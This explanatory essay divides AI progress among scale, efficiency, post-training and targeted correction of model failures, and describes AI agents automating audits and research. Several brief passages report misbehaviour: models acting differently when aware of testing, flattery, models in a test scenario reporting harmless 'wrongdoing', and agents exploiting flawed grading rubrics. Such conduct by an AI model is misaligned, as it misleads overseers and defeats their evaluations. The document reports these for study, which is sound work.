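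The lasting unevenness in Gans's model also follows from his assumption that new points fall as randomly as the old ones. He offers no measurements of real models to support this assumption. In his model, adding known points never makes any task worse, which conflicts with the reversals that Saxena and colleagues found. He also counts anything that makes coverage denser as scale, including training for a particular field, so his division doesn't exactly match the one between scale and correction.

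Gans's model is compatible with Sutton's lesson. As Econlib notes, Gans neither cites nor refutes Sutton, and more computation improves average quality in his model. Sutton doesn't claim that more computation makes the remaining errors predictable.

### Whether a larger model gains more from a correction

Scale could make corrections work better, because a larger base model may sometimes solve problems that a smaller one always fails, giving reinforcement learning successes to reward.

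Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested the effect of size directly. They took Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and trained them on the same set of more than 50,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They then tested them on 500 new problems of the same kind. The error rate L followed this formula:

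log L = −k × log D + E

D is the number of training problems, and E reflects where the model starts. The learning efficiency, k, measures how much the model gains from more problems. Doubling the number of problems would lower the error rate by about 7% if k were 0.1, and by about 13% if k were 0.2.

Larger models started with fewer errors and also had a higher k, so they needed fewer problems to reach the same error rate. The advantage levelled off:

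k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of K_max, the maximum efficiency. A model three times that size reaches 75% of the maximum, and one nine times that size reaches 90%. In the experiment, the gains in efficiency shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same limited compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model because it could train more. Llama 3 models followed a similar curve.

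Repetition could partly make up for a shortage of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times worked about as well as using the same total number of different problems, but 100 repetitions made the models worse at new problems. This is encouraging for developers with only a modest number of examples of a failure. However, the experiment covered many varied problems across a whole subject, so it doesn't show how few examples would correct a single reported mistake.

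An example in the prompt can also help a larger model, without further training. Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each of the contest's tasks. On all four tasks that had shown a steady decline with size, the decline stopped or reversed, and the largest PaLM model did better than it had without the example. But solved examples made every model that McKenzie and colleagues tested with them worse at rounding to significant digits.

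There is less evidence that corrections spread further in larger models. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, mathematics practice improved results on four other mathematics tests, from school arithmetic to competition problems, but barely helped with programming or science questions. The researchers did not measure how widely these gains spread at each model size. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles after the training, and the researchers suggest that intensive mathematics practice may interfere with other kinds of reasoning.

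## How much of the gain belongs to scale and how much to correction

If a larger model gains more than a smaller one from the same training, some of the improvement depends on size and training together. Saying how much of the improvement belongs to each requires choosing a rule for dividing that shared part.

### Why the shares depend on the order

Suppose a developer tests a small model and a large one, each with and without the same set of corrections. The scores are invented.

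| | Without the corrections | With the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 20 | 50 |
| **Large model** | 40 | 90 |

The large corrected model scores 70 points more than the small uncorrected one. If the developer scales up first, scale adds 20 points and correction then adds 50. If the developer corrects first, correction adds 30 points and scale then adds 40. Both breakdowns are accurate, because the corrections add 20 points more in the large model than in the small one, and those 20 points are counted toward whichever change comes second.

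The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing joint gains in 1953. It averages what each change adds over every possible order:

scale = ½ × [(40 − 20) + (90 − 50)] = 30

correction = ½ × [(50 − 20) + (90 − 40)] = 40

This rule gives scale 43% of the credit and correction 57%. With two changes, it splits the shared 20 points in half. That is a fair convention, but a developer who already has the large model and is deciding what to do next needs the gain from correcting that model, which is 50 points, rather than the average of 40.

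The calculation also needs all four scores. Outsiders usually see only the scores of an old model and a new one that differs in both size and training. If those scores are 20 and 90, almost any division of the gain between scale and correction is possible.

### Estimates of compute and efficiency

Most published estimates instead divide progress into additional compute and better use of it. They measure better use with a compute multiplier, the factor by which an improved method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a new one needs 10²⁵, the multiplier is 6. The multipliers of separate improvements are multiplied together, so researchers compare their logarithms. Two changes that each cut compute tenfold cut it 100-fold together, and each gets half the credit.

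To compare models several years apart, researchers need a scale that the best models don't outgrow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function used in reward models. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.51 for o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 4, GPT-4o would score 28% and o3 would score 88%.

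Using this scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Calculating the shares of progress due to efficiency and compute also requires an estimate of how fast compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. On those two figures, compute would account for about 44% of the combined growth and efficiency for 56%.

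In older estimates, compute contributed more than efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues start from an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew about ten-million-fold. On a log scale, compute's share of the combined gain is 62%. They also cite a critic who thinks the efficiency figure may be ten times too high, because efficiency and compute rose together and are hard to separate. If so, compute's share would be 68%.

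In these calculations, efficiency means everything except the amount of compute. It includes new architectures and better text, and a capability index also reflects gains from post-training, since benchmarks test finished models. Efficiency also includes corrections, but none of the estimates separates them out. Some corrections would barely affect the estimates. Removing the goblins from ChatGPT's answers, or the flattery from GPT-4o's, fixed something users cared about without making either model much better at the mathematics and programming questions that make up much of many benchmarks.

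### Two innovations that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern model and replaced its improvements with older methods, first one at a time and then in combination, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined saving was only a factor of 7.9, so some of the savings overlapped.

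The missing gains came mostly from changes whose value grows with compute. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary, to the transformer, which can look back at any earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gives the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold.

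The second change was in how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. Later work found that training text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. The two approaches differ little at small scale, but the first wastes a lot of compute at large scale.

| Source of the gain up to 2023 | Compute multiplier | Share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale |
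|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | about 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360** | **100%** |

These numbers are extrapolated from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the larger Olmo 3. The second row assumes that developers followed each recipe when it was current, which is unclear for many models. Gundlach and colleagues also left the gain from better data out of the total because they considered the existing estimates (up to a factor of three) too uncertain.

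If the reconstruction is roughly right, the old division between compute and efficiency is misleading. A developer with little compute would have gained far less from the transformer, which means that much of the efficiency gain depended on growing compute budgets. As in the example of the four models, part of the gain came from the two changes together.

Neither innovation was a correction in the sense used here. Rebalancing parameters and text did fix a mistake, but the mistake was in how researchers allocated compute, and they could find it without seeing a model give a wrong answer.

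### Better data against better model recipes

A 2026 experiment measured the part that Gundlach and colleagues had left out. The experimenters chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included architecture and training settings. The earliest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest came from a far larger web crawl, filtered by a program that had learned which text improves a model's performance.

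A model's loss depends on the text it trained on, so the experimenters compared scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 (1.51 per year), and six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7 (1.24 per year).

Improving the data and the recipes together multiplied the gain by 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold from multiplying the separate figures. If both separate figures start from the 2019 combination, the credit again depends on which is improved first. Improving the data first leaves a factor of only 1.25 for the recipes, while improving the recipes first leaves a factor of about 4 for the data. Averaging the logarithms over both orders gives data about 72% of the gain.

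The experiment used ten million times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the result could be different at the larger scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from clean text, whereas a large one can absorb bad text and still learn from the rest. Many improvements in model recipes prevent large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so their value can't show up in a run that was at no risk of either.

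The choice of test mattered too. Training on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including medical papers, patents and court opinions, gave worse results than training on the older dataset of Reddit links. The Pile's text was more varied, but much of it didn't help with English multiple-choice questions.

The datasets were mostly different selections from the same public web crawl, so the experiment leaves out the kinds of data most likely to involve correction, such as examples written by specialists. It also leaves out post-training. A filter that keeps pages likely to raise a test score can improve a model without anyone looking at the model's wrong answers.

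### Is algorithmic progress mostly progress in data?

Forecasters often call AI gains that compute can't explain "algorithmic progress". One AI researcher argues from experience that the term is misleading, because a large part of the progress since about 2022 has come from data. His main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. In his view, matching Qwen3's results with Llama 2's training data would take vastly more compute.

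He also thinks the newer data is better mainly because it matches what developers test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 may well answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better, but hardly anyone measures that. To produce the newer data, developers pay specialists to write questions, answers and worked reasoning for chosen skills.

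This argument would bring much of the measured efficiency gain closer to human correction than either of the experiments does. It has some weaknesses:

- Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better targeted. More training text takes more compute, so part of the difference between the two models is scale.
- Language models wrote much of the synthetic text. The compute they used doesn't appear in the bill for the model that learns from it.
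- The researcher himself counts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a real advance in method, although he notes that it depends on having the right tasks.
- Writing thousands of mathematics problems because mathematics is valuable is different from writing them because a model got some wrong. Only the second is correction, and a finished dataset doesn't record which it was.

The 2026 experiment supports the claim that, for small models, data mattered more than recipes. For large models, the main evidence still comes from comparisons like Qwen3 against Llama 2, where several things changed at once.

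### Equal pretraining loss, different scores

In late 2026 two leading developers published figures that make post-training easier to assess. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with figures for Anthropic (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

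OpenAI measured log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. It used natural logarithms instead of bits, so a value of 0.904 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect pretraining loss. If two models have the same pretraining loss but different abilities, they must differ in something else. The scores below use Anthropic's version of the capability index (AECI) and come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's post.

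| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so their models' losses can't be compared. Within each company, scores rose without a matching drop in loss. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss.

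Ho and colleagues had calculated their own scores a year earlier, mostly from public benchmark results. GPT-4o scored 1.77, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and o3 scored 2.51. Both sets of scores put the models in the same order, and in both, o3's gain over GPT-4o is a little more than twice GPT-4.5's. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on how Anthropic built its index.

Dividing the credit between pretraining and post-training requires a score that is missing. GPT-4o has the weaker base model and ordinary post-training, o3 has roughly the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 has a stronger base model without the extra reinforcement learning. The missing score is for a model that combines GPT-4.5's base with o3's training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.5 came much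 later and had newer post-training, so it can't replace the missing model.

Kaplan's post compares four Claude models of different sizes, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, that went through post-training at about the same time. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, with the other two in order between them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks stronger base models generalise better from alignment training, which would mean that scale makes a correction spread further. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour during the audit. Without scores from before post-training, it is also unclear how much that training improved the larger models.

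### What falling loss can explain

Pachocki gives pretraining most of the credit. He sees the many techniques that developers use mostly as ways of "*harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. The table is compatible with this view. o3's training may have made better use of abilities already present in GPT-4o's base model, as the experiments with many tries per problem suggested for smaller models. But even if it only harnessed those abilities, it raised the index score more than the improvement in pretraining from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did.

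OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for some years. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that the loss then changed little up to GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

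Then the loss began to fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. It reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that the capability index had not sped up nearly as much. A given drop in loss evidently doesn't raise the index by a fixed number of points.

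Part of the acceleration may come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured loss on code. Newer models train on more code, so they would improve at predicting it even if they had improved less at everything else. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. He still doubts that the acceleration is an illusion.

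Another, less dramatic explanation comes from a contributor to the forum LessWrong, who argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). This would fit the earlier report that OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone for 18 months. It plausibly explains the timing, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

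*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, applies similar reasoning to the capability index. Each company's scores accelerated once, with OpenAI's starting to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's doing the same in late 2025. The thread suggests that both accelerations may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration needs no separate explanation, such as help from AI coding agents.

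#### Lower loss without a larger training run

Kaplan's post gives reason to doubt that scale explains the recent fall in loss. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The larger Olmo 3 model, which was never near the frontier, took about 10²⁴. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, because algorithmic progress has been driving most of the growth in capability.

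The word "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another forum thread, one commenter notes that the largest models, such as Fable, may have used more. The thread also reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for a plot of OpenAI's losses against training compute. This would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs, but OpenAI hasn't published those numbers.

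Counting only the final training run also makes scale look less important than it was. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments and synthetic data as well as for the final run. A company might try a hundred variations on a training recipe and use only the best. Measuring only the final run would then miss the large amount of compute used to find that recipe.

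### How fast models improve at the same loss

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 covers one company and a few models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, extended it to 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model himself, on text from after the models' training data ended, and fitted a straight-line formula:

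index score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

Among models whose base models had the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is the value of c. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace remained when base-model loss was held constant. The 95% range is wide, from 35% to 75%.

Ivanov repeated the calculation with web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the result barely changed. This somewhat eases Ord's worry about code, at least for open models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's measurement was free of the problem.

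This is the closest thing to a published figure for the share of gains made outside pretraining, but it doesn't separate correction from other causes. The release date stands for everything that improved over time without lowering the base model's loss, including post-training methods, the amount of reinforcement learning, the length of the reasoning and any corrections. The other 48% isn't a share for scale either, because better data and architectures also lower the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

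Loss is also an imperfect measure of a base model's capability. Ivanov notes that a model that never produced the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite loss, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses a similar example. No developer would build such a model by accident, but smaller differences of this kind can give two equally useful base models different losses.

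Anthropic's recent models show how loosely the loss and the index score are connected. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell more than five times as much, to 0.237, but the score rose by 4.8 points.

### What the gain from post-training contains

Even if post-training accounted for all 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, nobody could call those points correction. At least three things changed together.

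First, OpenAI spent much more compute on reinforcement learning for the later models. The longer Olmo 3 run raised scores with no new prompts, so part of any such gain comes from training for longer on the same tasks.

Scores also depend on how long a model reasons when someone uses it. Ord has argued that much of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning comes from letting models reason for longer. Reasoning length usually differs between published scores. In the scores compiled by Ho and colleagues, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, while its predecessor had no reasoning mode.

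An invented example shows why this contribution is also hard to separate.

| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning** | 30% | 33% |
| **After reinforcement learning** | 40% | 75% |

The total gain is 45 percentage points. If the training is counted first, using short answers, it adds 10 points and longer reasoning adds the other 35, which supports Ord's reading. But longer reasoning adds only 3 points if it is counted before the training, because the model hasn't yet learned to use the extra length. The training then adds 42. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 26 points to the training and 19 to longer reasoning.

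The difference matters for cost, because a developer pays for training once, while long reasoning adds to the cost every time a person uses the model. A 35-point gain that requires 50 times as many tokens per answer is worth less to a user than the same gain with short answers.

Human-built tasks are the third ingredient. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments. Only tasks built in response to an observed failure count as corrections. A developer could identify those tasks from its internal records, but nobody could identify them from the finished model or its scores.

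Better pretraining data is ambiguous for the same reason. A team might add chemistry papers because models confused two compounds or because it had found a large archive, and the loss would fall by the same amount in either case.

### An experiment that would isolate correction

To measure what correction adds, a developer would have to vary diagnosis while keeping everything else the same. It could start with base models of several sizes, trained on the same text, and collect failures they share. One team would study those failures and build practice tasks to address them. A second team, equally skilled and given the same number of hours, would build tasks in the same subjects without seeing the failures. The first team's hours would have to include time spent on diagnosis and on ideas that didn't work, which the finished tasks don't show.

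The developer would then train three copies of each base model. One copy would train further on the old tasks, and the other two would each train on one team's tasks. All three would use the same amount of compute, measured in operations because difficult tasks can lead to longer attempts. They would also have the same limit on reasoning during testing. The table gives invented scores on new questions.

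| Extra practice | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| **More of the old tasks** | 22 | 43 |
| **New tasks, built without seeing the failures** | 35 | 60 |
| **New tasks, built from diagnosed failures** | 45 | 78 |

Here new tasks of any kind add 13 points to the small model and 17 to the large one. Diagnosis adds a further 10 and 18. Comparing only the first and last rows would overstate the gain from correction, at 23 and 35 points, because the small model would have gained more than half of its 23 points from new tasks that ignored its mistakes.

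The choice of test questions could easily decide the result. If all of them were variants of the diagnosed failures, the first team would have an unfair advantage. The developer should also test on a random sample of what users ask. Correction might do very well on the variants and add almost nothing on the random sample, which would mean that it worked but the failures were rare.

Training many copies of a leading model would be expensive, but a developer could get part of the answer from a single release by correcting a random 100 of 200 diagnosed failures and leaving the rest alone. Suppose 90 of the corrected failures disappear from the next version, along with 60 of the others. Those 60 disappeared without being corrected individually, so the direct effect of correcting a failure is to raise its chance of disappearing by about 30 percentage points.

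This cheaper version has one serious gap, because a correction with great breadth would also remove some of the failures in the untouched group, and the developer would wrongly credit those to scale. The broader the corrections, the more the developer would underestimate their effect. To find out how many of the 60 disappeared for this reason, the developer would still need to train at least one model without any of the corrections.

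Using small models would make the full experiment affordable, and Ai2 already publishes the text, code and intermediate model versions needed for it. But the transformer's advantage over older networks grew tenfold between the easiest test and the compute levels of 2017, so a result from one small model could be badly wrong for a large one. The experiment would need at least three model sizes to show whether the benefit of diagnosis grows, shrinks or stays the same with size.

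## When AI systems find and fix the failures

By the end of 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own) could do much of the work of correcting a model. That work includes finding a failure, explaining it, writing data or a grader, running the training, and checking that nothing else has got worse. AI had taken over some of these steps much more fully than others.

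### From human judges to AI judges

In RLHF, people compare a model's answers. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that gives part of that work to a model. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that an earlier model dodged awkward questions because labellers had rewarded evasive answers as harmless. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm and had a model apply them.

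First, the model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It criticised each answer against a principle, rewrote it, and was trained on the rewritten answers. Then a model read pairs of answers and chose the one that better satisfied a principle. If it gave one answer a probability of 70%, the reward model learned to prefer that answer with the same probability. The reward model still learned what was helpful from human comparisons. People rated the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was less evasive.

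People had found the evasiveness, worked out its cause and written the principles. The model took over the judging, which had needed the most labour.

By 2024 ChatGPT wrote programs well enough that labellers often overlooked the mistakes in them. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to point out these mistakes (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's programs and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good criticism should mention. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, labellers preferred the model's criticism to a person's 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

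### Finding failures

Petri, a program that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for faults in a model's behavior. A person writes a short instruction in plain English, such as to check whether the model encourages a user's delusions. An AI auditor then invents a situation and talks with the model for many turns, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the model tries to use. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try another approach. A second AI model scores each conversation for faults such as deception and flattery, and people read the ones that look worst.

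Anthropic's researchers first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models, working inside an invented company, tried to report its wrongdoing. The researchers then tested variants in which the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Models sometimes reported that too, and the researchers suspected that the models were following a familiar kind of story instead of weighing the harm. Petri made the behaviour easy to find, but people decided what to look for, noticed the odd result and designed the follow-up.

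Anthropic also uses a Claude model to review proposed changes to its software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website, before they reached users. The engineers who wrote the code had missed these bugs. The estimate does not include false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

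### Explaining failures

A routine software upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days. Crashes suit this kind of search because it is obvious whether a change has stopped them. Other failures are harder to spot, and somebody first had to notice that ChatGPT was making a habit of using the word "goblin" in its answers.

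Anthropic has also tested models on less clear-cut investigations, such as working out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Several Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the proposals from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

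The test deliberately used moments when the researchers had chosen poorly, so their choices were fairly easy to beat. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time against bad choices and 20% against good ones would beat the researcher 42% of the time overall. The real mix is unknown, and a Claude judge may favour proposals that resemble its own. On these figures, people probably still made better decisions overall, but a model could already have corrected many investigations that had gone wrong.

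### Writing data and graders

Language models already write much of the practice data, as they did for Olmo 3 and Llama 3. Graders still depend more on people. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each training method by how much of a gap it closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

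The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents, which designed all their own experiments, recovered 97%.

The agents worked for 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of compute. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. A good rubric matters more when agents spend 800 hours trying to raise a score, because they have more chances to exploit any flaw in it, as a model might exploit a spreadsheet grader that checks only the totals.

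### Running the training

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents were speeding up its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished an estimated 79% of tasks without human help when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

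Agents therefore still failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter tasks and about two thirds of the longer ones. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers assign, so they understate progress if researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, and that OpenAI nevertheless considers humans "still central to AI development".

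Anthropic reports a higher success rate for Claude on its most open-ended programming tasks, 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and a Claude model judged whether Claude had succeeded. Claude does best when people set the goal and the checks in advance. When Anthropic asked it to speed up the code that trains a small model, Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how slow the starting code was.

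### Checking for regressions

AI models run and score many of the tests that developers use before a release. People decide what the tests should cover and whether a bad result should stop the release. An AI auditor told to look for flattery might well have caught it in the 2025 GPT-4o update before release. Without that instruction, the auditor could have taken users' approval as a sign of success, as OpenAI did.

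Anthropic says that its staff's capacity to review code has also become a bottleneck. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Speeding up separate jobs may not speed up a whole company if the slowest job sets the pace. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from the evaluation group METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace in the period starting in March 2024.

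| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index (AECI) | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which are the ones AI agents handle best.

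Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

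Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the figure just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

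### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic's models used to improve by 1 unit a year and now improve by 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the extra 0.9. That is 0.72 units, or about 38% of the current pace.

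METR's reasons for its estimate are redacted. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, works out what the estimate would imply about the people at Anthropic. She treats capability as the product of training compute and compute multipliers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. With the earlier estimate that efficiency supplied 56% of progress, they would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast (1.56 ÷ 0.56).

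Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

speed of finding multipliers = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, a 2.8-fold increase in speed requires almost eight times as much effective labour. Cotra suggests that the required multiple was four to nine at first and is perhaps ten by now, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and concise as before.

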